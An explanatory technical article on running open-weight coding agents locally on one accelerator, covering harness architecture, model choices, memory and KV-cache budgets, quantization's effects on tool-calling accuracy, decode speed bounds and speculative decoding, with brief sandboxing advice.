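# Open-weight coding agents on a single accelerator: what they can do and how to sandbox them

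## What a local coding agent consists of

A coding agent combines a language model with a program that lets it work on software. The agent reads and edits a project's files, runs commands such as the project's tests, and continues based on their output. Many programmers know coding agents as subscription services, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, whose models run in a data centre. A local coding agent does the same kind of work with a model that the user has downloaded and runs on a single accelerator, meaning the chip that does the model's arithmetic and its attached memory. The accelerator may be a gaming graphics card, a small desktop machine or one data-centre card.

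A local coding agent has four parts. The weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that make up the model, fixed during training and stored in large files. An inference server, such as llama.cpp, Ollama or vLLM, loads those files and answers requests for text. The harness is the program that supplies the model's input, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and returns the results to the model. Codex, Claude Code and Alibaba's Qwen Code are harnesses. The execution environment is where the agent's commands run, including the files, programs, passwords and network connections they can reach. It is easy to overlook because nobody has to install it. In the simplest set-up, it is the user's own account on the machine.

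Users can swap these parts. In *Using Local Coding Agents*, a mid-2026 tutorial, Raschka serves one of Alibaba's Qwen models through Ollama and explains how to connect it to Qwen Code, Codex or Claude Code. Other pairings work, but Raschka expects a developer that publishes both a model and a harness to have tuned the model for that harness.

### One turn of a bug fix

Suppose a program that imports dates from a spreadsheet records 3 April as 4 March, and its import test fails. The developer types a request into the harness, asking the agent to find and fix the cause.

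The harness puts that sentence inside a much longer text, along with standing instructions, a description of every tool the model may use and the arguments each takes, and often a file of notes about the project. It then sends everything to the inference server as a web request, which never leaves the computer on a one-machine set-up. For example, *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-4bit*, a model page by AlgeaFok on the download site Hugging Face, configures a harness named Hermes to use a server at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself.

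The server splits the text into tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model takes in and produces. Qwen3.8-27B has a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens. Inference then runs in two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results that it will need later. In decode, it produces the output, normally one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

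Many current models begin their output with written reasoning, as Qwen3.8-27B does by default. In this example, a tool call follows the reasoning. A tool call is a structured request for the harness to act. It names a tool, here the one for running shell commands, and gives the argument, here the command that starts the import test.

So far the model has only produced text, and the project is unchanged. Raschka's test questions stop at this point. A script checks whether the model's tool call names the right tool with the right arguments, but the call is never run. Some of the failures were errors of judgement, as when a model asked the user for clarification although the sensible next step was to open a file. Another was a formatting error, in which a model added stray text after the structured part and the script could not parse the result.

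If the call is well formed, the harness checks it against its permission rules, may ask the developer to approve it, and runs the command in the execution environment. The test prints that it expected 2026-04-03 and got 2026-03-04. The harness completes the turn by appending this output to the conversation below the tool call and sending the conversation back to the server.

On the next turn the model might call one tool to open the date-handling file, another to replace a month-first format with a day-first one, and then the test command again. Once the test passes, the model writes an answer without a tool call, and the harness shows it to the developer and stops.

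The model doesn't remember the project between requests, so the harness has to resend whatever the model needs (the server may keep stored results to save time). File contents, test output and earlier reasoning therefore accumulate in the conversation, and all of it has to fit in the context window, the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. According to Qwen's model card, the documentation published with the weights, Qwen3.8-27B has a window of 262,144 tokens, which a scaling method can extend to a million. The accelerator's memory often imposes a lower limit.

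The developer's request and the output of commands go into the same context, so a sentence in a source file or an error message can influence what the model does next.

### Open weights, dense models and mixtures of experts

Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, under the terms of its licence. An open-source model also comes with its complete source code, training data and methods, according to BusinessLive's *OpenAI releases first open-weight AI language models* (2025).

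A hosted model runs on its provider's hardware, and the user reaches it over the network. Many hosted models are closed, but companies can host open-weight models too. Ollama is best known for running models locally, but it also sells access to models in its own cloud. One of these is GLM 5.2, a model too large for consumer hardware that Raschka ranked as the strongest open-weight model in mid-2026. A developer who selects it in Ollama still sends code to a data centre, even though the model's weights are open.

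Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use for each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. NVIDIA's *New Open Source Qwen3-Next Models Preview Hybrid MoE Architecture Delivering Improved Accuracy* describes a model with 512 routed experts and one shared expert. It activates ten experts per token, so it computes with 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters. Its name, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, includes both numbers, a convention other developers have adopted.

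Using only some experts for each token saves computation, but the accelerator should still hold all of them because any may be needed for the next token. Total size therefore still determines what fits. Artificial Analysis' *Nanbeige has released Nanbeige4.3-33B scoring 20 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 552 billion parameters, with 16 billion active. Even at four bits per parameter, its weights would take about 276 GB, nearly twice the 141 GB on NVIDIA's H200, a data-centre card.

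### The machines, and the models that fit them

Single accelerators fall into three rough classes by memory. High-end gaming cards have 24 or 32 GB. In unified-memory machines, the main processor and the graphics processor share one pool, which is 128 GB in desktops such as NVIDIA's DGX Spark and in some Macs. Among data-centre cards, NVIDIA's H100 has 80 GB, its H200 has 141 GB, and some newer cards have more.

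Almost every model in the smaller classes runs quantized, with fewer bits per weight than the developer used. In *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local*, an article about Microsoft's software for running models locally, Meswani (2026) puts Qwen3.8-27B at about 18 GB with four-bit weights. This leaves room for a context of up to 64,000 tokens on a 24 GB card, or up to the full 262,000 on a card with 32 GB or more.

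As of early December 2026, five open-weight models cover the range. The last column is a rough guide for weights at about four bits.

| Model | Developer | Total parameters | Active per token | Licence | Released | Smallest comfortable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 35B | 3B | Apache 2.0 | 4 December 2026 | 32 GB card |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Thinking Machines Lab | 26.4B | 3.4B | see the terms with the weights | 20 November 2026 | 32 GB Mac |
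| Nanbeige4.3-33B | Nanbeige (BOSS Zhipin) | 33B | all (dense) | Apache 2.0 | October 2026 | 32 GB card |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27B | all (dense) | Apache 2.0 | August 2026 (Qwen3.8 series) | 24 GB card |
| Laguna S 2.1 | Poolside | 118B | 8B | OpenMDW-1.1 | 21 July 2026 | 80 GB card or 128 GB machine |

Qwen4-35B-A3B is the newest model. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported its release on 4 December, with a context window of a million tokens and a quantized version that runs on a single graphics card. The site did not specify which card. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an earlier model with the same total size, is about a 22 GB download. Raschka measured up to 30 GB in use with long contexts, so 32 GB of memory is a safer assumption than 24 GB.

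IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先* describes the unusual design of Inkling 2 Mini. The model's 24 layers form four blocks of six, and each token passes through the two middle blocks three times. Each token uses 3.4 billion distinct weights, or 5.4 billion counting the repeats. The developer also pruned the experts in each layer from 384 to the 128 most frequently used. The model runs through Ollama on any Mac with at least 32 GB of memory, and it also runs on the DGX Spark. IT之家 doesn't mention a licence, so a company would want to read the terms before building on the model.

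The two dense models, Qwen3.8-27B and Nanbeige4.3-33B, are close in size, and both use Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that allows commercial use. FriendliAI's *How this was quantized* reproduces the licence entry from Qwen3.8-27B's model card. Nanbeige4.3-33B comes from Nanbeige, the research team of the recruitment platform BOSS Zhipin. Le Fil IA's *Nanbeige publie Nanbeige4.3-33B, un modèle ouvert de 33 milliards de paramètres* (2026) reported its release on 25 October. Nanbeige4.3-33B has a context window of about 524,000 tokens, twice that of Qwen3.8-27B, but it handles only text, whereas Qwen3.8-27B also accepts images and video.

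According to *Nanbeige 4.3 33B* (Maldonado, 2026), the unquantized Nanbeige weights take 66 GB, which requires a data-centre card or a 128 GB machine. Artificial Analysis describes the model as small enough for a laptop, which could be true of a four-bit version. Scaling Microsoft's 18 GB figure by parameter count gives about 22 GB for that version.

Laguna S 2.1 is a larger model, with 118 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, and a context window of up to a million tokens, according to Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026). Poolside (2026) said in a press release the same day that the model runs on one DGX Spark. It must have meant a quantized version, because the weights alone would take up 236 GB at 16 bits.

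### Why people run agents on their own hardware

Confidentiality is probably the reason vendors emphasize most. Poolside points to customers in government, defence and other regulated fields who want sensitive code to stay inside their own environment, and Meswani makes the same case for individual developers. Both companies have a product to promote, but if the server and the harness run on the user's machine, source code doesn't have to be sent to a model provider.

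That holds for the text the model processes, but not necessarily for other data. Raschka recommends having an established coding agent audit a new harness before installing it. He reports that such an audit of Qwen Code found it could send usage data to Alibaba's servers, even with a local model, unless the user switched this off. The data included session identifiers and information about the tools and model in use. The harnesses Codex, Claude Code and Cline have similar defaults.

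A more modest motive is working offline, on trains and aeroplanes or in places with poor connections. The financial case is mixed. A local model is free to run apart from hardware and electricity, so spending is predictable and unaffected by a provider's price rises, but the hardware has to be paid for first. Raschka, who owns a DGX Spark, was still doing most daily work with Codex and Claude Code, partly because the subscription limits were generous enough that cost had not become a worry. The financial argument seems strongest for teams that would otherwise pay by the token for a large and steady volume of agent work, the buyers Poolside is targeting.

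Control over model versions gets less attention than price, though it may matter more to some users. A provider can replace a hosted model with a newer one that is better overall but breaks an existing workflow. A downloaded model changes only when its owner changes it. Raschka adds that familiarity with open-weight models is a useful fallback in case providers restrict what their services may do.

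In the simplest local set-up, the commands a model proposes run on the same machine as the model. That machine may also hold the developer's other projects, browser sessions and access keys. With that set-up, someone who chose a local model because their code was too sensitive to send away has put an agent that can run commands on the machine that holds that code.

Capability and security therefore have to be examined together. An agent needs to run tests to check its own repairs, but without further limits, permission to run tests also lets it run other code, because tests are programs that the agent can edit. The audit of Qwen Code found that it could read workspace files by default, generally asked for approval before writing files, and had strict approval controls on shell commands. A permissive mode removes those checks. Raschka prefers to keep agents on a separate computer, and suggests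 a virtual machine or a separate user account as the practical compromise.

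## Fitting the model and its context into memory

A model runs well on an accelerator only if its weights, its context and the server's working data all fit into memory together. The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but the context grows with every file the agent opens.

The part that grows is the KV cache. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and most designs have an attention layer at every level, which relates the token to earlier ones. For this purpose the layer computes two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value. The inference server stores them because recomputing them for every new token would be very slow. The memory budget is then:

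- memory = weights + KV cache + buffers
- weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8
- KV cache = 2 × full-attention layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Each attention layer has several KV heads with separate keys and values, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value vector. Buffers hold intermediate results. Their size depends on the server and its settings, so it is easier to measure than to predict.

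### Qwen3.8-27B on a 24 GB card

According to Qwen's model card, 16 of the 64 layers in Qwen3.8-27B use full attention, each with 4 KV heads of dimension 256. Storing the keys and values for these layers at 2 bytes per number takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token, so a context of 65,536 tokens takes about 4.3 GB.

Meswani reports that the four-bit weights take 18 GB, which brings the total to 22.3 GB. Graphics card makers count memory in binary units, so a 24 GB card holds about 25.8 billion bytes. That leaves about 3.5 GB for buffers and the computer's display. The fit is tight, and Microsoft's software also compresses the cache and moves some data to the computer's main memory.

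A 16-bit cache for the model's full window of 262,144 tokens would take 17.2 GB, bringing the total with the weights to 35.2 GB. This is slightly more than a 32 GB card holds, so Microsoft's claim that such a card can serve the full window must depend on a compressed cache.

Window size also matters when comparing a local set-up with published scores. Qwen ran several of its coding benchmarks with a 256K window, four times what Microsoft offers on a 24 GB card. The model card recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens for reasoning alone in agent work, within a context of a million tokens. The cache for a million tokens would take about 65 GB.

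### Why similar models need very different caches

Devstral Small 2, a coding model from Mistral, has 24 billion parameters, fewer than Qwen3.8-27B, but its cache is two and a half times as large. All 40 of its layers use full attention. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 52 such layers for Nanbeige4.3-33B.

| Model | Full-attention layers | KV heads × dimension | Cache per token, 16-bit | At 65,536 tokens | At 262,144 tokens |
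|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16 of 64 | 4 × 256 | 64 KiB | 4.3 GB | 17.2 GB |
| Devstral Small 2 | 40 of 40 | 8 × 128 | 160 KiB | 10.7 GB | 42.9 GB |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 52 of 52 | 8 × 128 | 208 KiB | 14.0 GB | 55.8 GB |

Nanbeige4.3-33B's four-bit weights take about 22 GB, and the model would need 36 GB in total with a context of 65,536 tokens. A 32 GB card can hold it only with a shorter context or a compressed cache. At the model's advertised window of 524,288 tokens, the cache alone would take 112 GB.

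Qwen3.8-27B saves memory through its other 48 layers, which use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet. Each of these layers keeps a table of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives, instead of storing a key and a value for every token. The tables for all 48 layers should take about 75 MB at 16 bits, based on the dimensions on the model card, regardless of context length. If those layers used full attention with the same heads as the model's full-attention layers, their cache would exceed that size after 384 tokens and add nearly 13 GB at 65,536 tokens.

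A fixed table cannot preserve every detail of a long text, which is presumably why Alibaba keeps full attention in every fourth layer. NVIDIA describes the same pattern in the earlier Qwen3-Next.

Some models limit how many previous tokens a layer can attend to. In Inkling 2 Mini, five of every six layers attend to only the most recent 1,024 tokens. Raschka's figure of 192 KiB of cache per token counts all the layers, including the repeated passes, but after the first 1,024 tokens only the remaining, global layers add to the cache. It then grows by about 32 KiB per token, half the rate of Qwen3.8-27B.

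Another design, multi-head latent attention, stores one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. The Kaitchup, a newsletter on running models cheaply, calculates the memory use for a GLM model with 47 layers. Each layer stores 576 numbers per token, so all the layers together take 54,144 bytes per token, or about 1.8 GB at 32,000 tokens. The general formula doesn't apply to such models, so a user has to check the attention type as well as the number of layers.

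### How quantization works

Developers usually publish weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a smaller set of levels. Four bits can encode only 16 levels. If all the weights in a layer shared the same 16, a few large weights would stretch the range so far that most small weights would round to zero. Quantization programs therefore divide the weights into blocks, often of 32 or 128, and store a separate scale for each block.

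If the largest weight in a block is 0.14 and the codes run from −7 to 7, the scale is 0.14 ÷ 7 = 0.02. A weight of 0.051 is 2.55 steps from zero, so it rounds to 3, and the server reads it back as 0.06. With 8-bit codes from −127 to 127, the steps are about eighteen times finer, and the same weight comes back as 0.0507. FP8, another common 8-bit format, uses floating-point numbers, whose values lie closer together near zero.

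The scales take up memory too. One 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight in a block of 32, and an eighth of a bit in a block of 128. Smaller blocks take more memory but usually approximate the original weights more closely.

Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, run sample text through the model to decide how to round its weights. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to offset each error. AWQ identifies the weights that most affect each layer's output and rescales them so that rounding causes less error. Both keep the computation's intermediate results at 16 bits.

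Four-bit files also contain parts at higher precision. mattbucci's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ*, a four-bit version of the model, keeps the image encoder, the output layer and some small parts of the linear-attention layers in BF16. The output layer alone has about 1.27 billion weights, so leaving it at 16 bits adds nearly 2 GB. This helps explain why four-bit Qwen3.8-27B can take 18 GB, or about 5.3 bits per parameter, when the formula predicts 13.5 GB. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) reports four-bit files about 3.4 times smaller than the originals, not four times.

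A server can similarly round each key and value as it writes them to the cache. The cache of Qwen3.8-27B falls to 32 KiB per token at 8 bits, and to 16 KiB plus the scales at 4 bits. Users can set the precision of the weights and the cache separately, and the effect of each on an agent needs a separate test.

### What fewer bits do to an agent

Most of the evidence that four-bit weights are nearly as good as the originals comes from single-turn tests, in which a model answers only once. An agent acts on its own earlier output, so a small error can spread to later steps, or the agent can fix it by reading an error message and trying again.

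Mehboob and colleagues tested this on competition programming problems from OJBench, letting the models run their code up to five times per problem before submitting it. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used τ²-bench, in which an agent resolves a simulated customer's request by calling tools. Both studies quantized the weights and left the cache at full precision or at the server's normal setting. *UltraQuant* (2026) tested cache quantization instead, using SWE-bench Lite, where an agent repairs real software issues and the project's own tests grade the result.

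| Study | Part at 4 bits | Model | Tasks | 16-bit score | 4-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehboob and colleagues | Weights (AWQ) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 115 problems, 3 runs each | 13.9% | 10.7% |
| Mehboob and colleagues | Weights (AWQ) | Devstral-Small-2507 | 115 problems, 3 runs each | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| Jang and colleagues | Weights (AWQ) | Gemma-4-31B | 114 telecom tasks, 4 runs each | 66.7% | 65.4% |
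| Jang and colleagues | Weights (AWQ) | Qwen3.6-27B | 114 telecom tasks, 4 runs each | 96.3% | 96.9% |
| Jang and colleagues | Weights (AWQ) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 114 telecom tasks, 4 runs each | 98.2% | 96.3% |
| *UltraQuant* | Cache | MiniMax M2.5 | 100 SWE-bench Lite tasks | 62% | 59% |

None of the weight comparisons shows a statistically significant loss after correction for the number of tests. But the models solved so few of the programming problems at any precision that the experiment could easily have missed a real loss there. On those problems, all three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder scored lower with both AWQ and GPTQ, and the largest solved almost a quarter fewer under AWQ, a result that narrowly missed significance. The models are also one or two generations old.

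Quantization changed the agents' behaviour more clearly than their scores. Over the three repetitions, the smallest Qwen model at 16 bits solved 17 problems without running any code and 10 after running code at least once. Under AWQ, it solved none without running code and 25 after running it. A user who disabled code execution could therefore see a large drop from quantization that does not appear in the final scores. Devstral tried to use the code-running tool less often when quantized, falling from 42% of problems at 16 bits to 27% under AWQ and 21% under GPTQ. Most of its calls were malformed at every precision.

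Jang and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-4-31B. In the telecom tasks, the share of its calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% with 16-bit weights to 38.3% with four-bit weights. Nearly all of those calls named tools belonging to the simulated customer, such as a switch for aeroplane mode. The 16-bit model made the same mistakes, but less often.

The score hardly changed because τ²-bench allows ten failed calls before it ends an episode, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues recalculated the results from existing logs with a limit of two failures, the gap between the precisions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. They did not rerun the benchmark, but the reasoning is convincing. Coding harnesses also tend to return an error and let the model try again, so they can hide the same damage, though the retries use extra tokens and time. Retries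 do not help if the wrong call was valid and deleted something.

Their explanation is that rounding adds a little noise to the model's choice of each token. The noise changes the choice only when two options were almost tied, and the model was already making occasional mistakes in those cases. Qwen3.6-27B almost never called a missing tool at 16 bits, and its rate barely changed at four bits. However, a high error rate at 16 bits does not guarantee a large increase at four. The mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 had nearly the same rate as the 31B model at 16 bits, but its rate rose only from 19.3% to 23.1%.

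The server can restrict the model to the names of available tools when it makes a call, or the harness can list those tools after each failed call and ask for a correction. Jang and colleagues tried the second method, and four-bit Gemma-4-31B reached 71.3%, higher than the 16-bit version scored without it. Eight-bit weights produced no significant loss in any of their comparisons, so they look like the safer choice where they fit in memory.

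Results from customer service may not carry over to long coding tasks. Dong and colleagues (2025) tested compressed models on twelve kinds of agent task. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports that in those tests, four-bit weights lowered performance by 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool use, but by 10% to 15% on real-world applications. This is the strongest evidence here that small losses on individual steps can understate the loss on whole tasks.

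The evidence on cache quantization is weaker. MiniMax M2.5 solved 62 tasks with either a 16-bit or an 8-bit cache, and 61 and 59 with two 4-bit methods. Differences this small could be chance, and the experiment kept the cache for the first and last two attention layers at 16 bits. In a second test, with Qwen3-235B, both 4-bit methods beat the 8-bit one, which also suggests noise. Both models have more than 200 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to a 27-billion-parameter model that stores keys and values in only 16 of its layers.

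For the models that people run on one card, the evidence is often even weaker. FriendliAI hosts an 8-bit version of Qwen3.8-27B whose creator checked that it produced coherent, correct text but did not benchmark it against the original. *RFI8 Activation-Aware Quant* measures perplexity for another 8-bit version, which reflects how well the model predicts the next token in a text. Perplexity averages over thousands of tokens, so a rare error in a tool's name would barely affect it.

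Some model publishers are more cautious. *Qwen3.6 35B A3B NVFP4*, a four-bit version for the 32 GB RTX 5090, comes in two variants. Its creator recommends the main variant for tool calls and other structured output, and the variant with an 8-bit output layer mostly for free-form text. But the same page recommends a four-bit cache for both. A team with its own test tasks could check such advice by counting invalid tool calls as well as finished tasks at each precision.

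### Keeping part of the model off the card

If a mixture-of-experts model is too large for the card, a user can set llama.cpp to keep the experts in the computer's main memory and the attention layers and KV cache on the card. Laguna S 2.1 needs at least 59 GB at four bits, but the experts take up most of that. A computer with a 24 GB card and 64 GB or more of main memory could therefore hold it in theory.

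Keeping expert weights in main memory slows the model down, because the card or the main processor has to fetch the chosen experts from that slower memory for every token. A dense model gains less from this approach, since every token needs all the weights stored there. On a unified-memory machine, moving weights to main memory saves no space because there is only one pool.

Embedding tables are easier to move off the accelerator. An embedding table holds a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Some recent models add much larger tables with rows for short sequences of tokens, called n-grams. Raschka's gallery includes an experimental Qwen model with 51 billion parameters in such tables, in addition to a core of 125 billion. A model looks up only a few rows for each token, so a server can leave the tables in main memory or read them from a fast disk.

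Qwen's download page lists 57 billion parameters for Qwen4-35B-A3B, 22 billion more than the name suggests, and the unquantized files take about 114 GB. The extra parameters are probably n-gram tables. Clubic's *Qwen4 en local* reports that four-bit versions need 21 to 25 GB of main and graphics memory combined. Storing all 57 billion parameters at four bits would take 28.5 GB, so these versions must compress part of the model further or leave part of it on disk.

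Users can also move the cache out of the accelerator's memory. *KVMem* (2026) describes a system for running million-token agent sessions on a consumer card and tests it with models including Qwen3.8-27B, whose cache at that length would not fit in the card's memory. The agent test shows little about how the method affects results, because it covered only 16 DeepSWE benchmark tasks and the comparison models used a different harness.

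### Why models need more memory than their specifications suggest

A model's file is often larger than its name implies. *Qwen3.8-27B · INT8 W8A16 · BF16 MTP*, an 8-bit version of a model with 27 billion parameters, takes 31.6 GB instead of the 27 GB expected at 8 bits per parameter. It keeps some components at 16 bits, including one that drafts several tokens ahead.

Its creator measured its memory use on two 24 GB cards. The loaded model took about 31.9 GB, and the server had room for 266,537 tokens of cache, or about 8.7 GB at 8 bits. That left roughly 11 GB across the two cards for buffers, linear-attention tables and the margin that the server keeps free. One large card would avoid some duplication, but a budget that counts only weights and cache would still be too low.

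A harness that runs several agents at once needs cache space for each conversation, although the server can share the part that is identical. Four equal requests would get about 66,000 tokens each from the pool above. Linear attention also uses memory, because the server reserves a separate set of tables for each request it may handle. Tables for 32 requests would take about 2.4 GB in Qwen3.8-27B at 16 bits, and twice that at 32 bits. mattbucci therefore sets the limit to one request at a time when a user wants the longest possible context.

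Clubic warns that Ollama's default download of Qwen4-35B-A3B takes 36 to 37 GB, which is too much for a 24 GB card, although smaller four-bit versions fit.

A server that cannot compute with a file's compressed format may unpack the weights to 16 bits when loading them. An 8-bit model with 24 billion parameters would then need 48 GB for its weights instead of 24 GB. Other programs keep the weights compressed in memory and unpack small pieces during the computation. Jang and colleagues ran FP8 weights this way on NVIDIA's A100, which has no hardware for FP8 arithmetic.

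Published accounts of unexpected memory use also need checking. FP8 uses one byte per parameter, so the weights of Devstral 2, which has 123 billion parameters, should take about 123 GB. *What Open-Weight LLMs Actually Fit on a Single H200*, by the consultancy Fruition, expected 62 GB, which assumes half a byte per parameter, and so reports the measured 119.5 GiB (about 128 GB) as roughly double. It attributes the doubling to vLLM, which compressed 16-bit weights while loading them because, it says, Mistral offered no FP8 version. SGLang's guide to serving the model, *Devstral 2*, says that Mistral published it as FP8 weights.

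However, only about 5 GB of memory remained for the cache, enough for 31,000 tokens. vLLM normally uses only about 90% of a card's memory, which would account for much of the shortfall.

Fruition also found that the harness Cline added 25,000 to 30,000 tokens of instructions to the start of every request, which left Devstral 2 almost no room for code. On another set-up, with a 65,536-token limit, vLLM rejected about one in three multi-turn requests, and Cline showed only an endless loading symbol. Microsoft's configuration of Qwen3.8-27B on a 24 GB card has almost the same limit. Someone using Cline with it would need to shorten the conversation regularly, choose a harness with a smaller prompt, or buy a card with more memory.

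## How fast one accelerator runs an agent

Once a model fits in memory, its speed depends mainly on how many calculations the accelerator can do per second and on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from memory per second. Calculation speed limits prefill, while memory bandwidth limits decode when one person uses the model.

### Why prefill and decode have different limits

For each token, a model does roughly two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For Qwen3.8-27B that is 54 billion operations. NVIDIA rates the RTX 5090, its 32 GB gaming card, at about 210 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the arithmetic for one token takes about 0.26 milliseconds. But the card also has to read the weights from memory. At four bits they take up 18 GB, which the card reads at 1,792 GB per second. That takes 10 milliseconds, nearly forty times as long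 as the arithmetic.

Decode produces one token at a time, so the server rereads all the weights for each one, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle. In prefill, the server can read each layer's weights once and apply them to 2,048 tokens together. Reading still takes 10 milliseconds in total, but the arithmetic takes about 530 milliseconds. At best, the card would process nearly 4,000 input tokens per second, compared with 100 output tokens. Real prefill is slower, partly because this estimate leaves out the extra arithmetic for attention over a long context.

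A data centre serving many users can share each read of the weights among their requests, but a developer running one agent gets no such benefit.

### The bandwidth bound

This gives an upper limit on the speed of ordinary single-user decode:

- tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The bandwidths below come from NVIDIA's and Apple's specifications. The last column assumes a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters at exactly four bits each, so generating a token requires reading 1.5 GB of weights.

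| Machine | Bandwidth | Bound, 18 GB dense model | Bound, 3B active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 15 tokens/s | 182 tokens/s |
| MacBook Pro, M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 34 tokens/s | 409 tokens/s |
| RTX 5090 | 1,792 GB/s | 100 tokens/s | 1,195 tokens/s |
| H200 | 4,800 GB/s | 267 tokens/s | 3,200 tokens/s |

The DGX Spark has four times as much memory as the RTX 5090 but less than a sixth of the bandwidth. It can hold larger models, but it is much slower at running a dense model that fits on both machines.

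The server also reads the KV cache for every token it generates, so an agent slows down as its conversation grows. With 65,536 tokens in context, Qwen3.8-27B's 16-bit cache adds 4.3 GB, which lowers the bound from 100 to 80 tokens per second on the RTX 5090 and from 15 to 12 on the DGX Spark.

For dense models, measured speeds come fairly close to the bound. Pinggy's *Best Open Source LLMs for Coding to Self-Host in 2026* (2026) quotes Meta's figure of 74.9 tokens per second on an RTX 5090 for Muse Glimmer 30B, a dense model slightly larger than Qwen3.8-27B. If Meta used a four-bit version of about 18 GB, that is three quarters of the bound.

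In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes running a 17 GB version of that model on a DGX Spark and an M5 Max MacBook Pro. One 3,715-token answer took 137 seconds, or 27 tokens per second. It almost certainly came from the MacBook, again at about three quarters of the machine's upper bound, because ordinary decoding on the DGX Spark could not exceed 16 tokens per second with a file of that size. A much longer answer averaged only 20 tokens per second. The growing cache explains a small part of that drop, and heat may explain some of the rest.

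Mixture-of-experts models fall much further short of their speed bound. Raschka, in *Local Open-Weight LLMs in Coding Harnesses*, puts models of about 30 billion parameters at roughly 40 tokens per second on a Mac or a DGX Spark, which is less than a quarter of the DGX Spark's bound for 3 billion active parameters. Part of the gap arises because real four-bit files are larger than the ideal. The rest probably comes from work that doesn't shrink with the weights, such as starting hundreds of small computations, choosing experts and reading the cache. A few extra milliseconds per token matter a great deal when the bound is 5.5 milliseconds, but make little difference to a dense model that already needs 66 milliseconds on the same machine.

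Even so, 40 tokens per second is more than twice what a DGX Spark can reach with ordinary decoding of the dense 27B model. Raschka compares that speed to GPT 5.5 in a Pro subscription and considers it usable for everyday work.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding gets around the bound by producing several tokens for each reading of the weights. It relies on the arithmetic capacity that ordinary decode leaves idle. Suppose the model is repairing the date import and has just written the start of a format string:

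1. A small, fast drafter proposes the next four tokens, for example `%d`, `/%m`, `/%y` and a closing quotation mark.
2. The main model processes all four in one pass, as it would in prefill, and computes its own choice at each position.
3. The server compares the two from left to right. The main model agrees with `%d` and `/%m` but prefers `/%Y`, the code for a four-digit year.
4. The server keeps the two matching tokens, adds the main model's `/%Y`, and discards the rest of the draft. One pass has produced three tokens, and the drafter starts again from there.

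If all four proposals match, the pass produces a fifth token as well, because the main model has also computed what follows the draft.

When the main model always takes its most likely token, the result is the same as without a drafter, apart from tiny numerical differences. Many models instead choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, which requires a different acceptance rule. If the drafter gave a token probability q and the main model gives it p, the server accepts it with probability min(1, p/q). If the server rejects the token, it draws a replacement from the tokens that the main model considered more likely than the drafter did, in proportion to the difference. Each token then appears exactly as often as it would with the main model alone, so a poor drafter slows generation but does not make the answers worse.

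The gain depends on how often the main model accepts a drafted token. If the chance is α for each token and the drafter proposes k tokens, the average yield per pass is:

- tokens per pass = (1 − α^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, a pass yields 3.4 tokens. If drafting each token takes 5% as long as a pass of the main model, the speed-up is 3.4 ÷ 1.2, or 2.8. With α = 0.5 the speed-up falls to 1.6, and with α = 0.1 the system runs slightly slower than without a drafter. Code that repeats names and patterns already in the file is easier to draft than unusual reasoning.

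Multi-token prediction uses a small extra component of the main model as the drafter. The model's developer trains this component to predict further ahead from the main model's internal state, and the server runs it repeatedly to draft several tokens. According to Unsloth's guide to running the model, *Qwen3.8*, this needs 1 to 2 GB of extra memory. On a 24 GB card with a context of 65,536 tokens, that would come out of the 3.5 GB left for buffers and the display.

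DFlash uses a separate small network that drafts a whole block of upcoming tokens in one pass. A longer draft therefore adds little time, while multi-token prediction has to run its component again for each additional token. Microsoft's local software uses a later version, DFlash2, for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Without drafting | Multi-token prediction | DFlash or DFlash2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B, RTX 5090 | 74.9 tokens/s | not given | 233.4 tokens/s |
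| Fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B | 46 tokens/s | 91 tokens/s | 180 tokens/s |

Meta's figures in the first row give a speed-up of 3.1, so the main model must have accepted more than two drafted tokens per pass on average. The second row comes from AICrier's *Qwen3.8 Coder390 Tames Runaway Reasoning* (2026), a news summary of reported speeds for a version of the model with extra training. The speed-ups there are 2.0 and 3.9. Generating 46 tokens per second from 18 GB of weights takes at least 830 GB per second of memory bandwidth, so these speeds are not from a DGX Spark or a MacBook. With Meta's speed-up, a DGX Spark would reach at most about 47 tokens per second.

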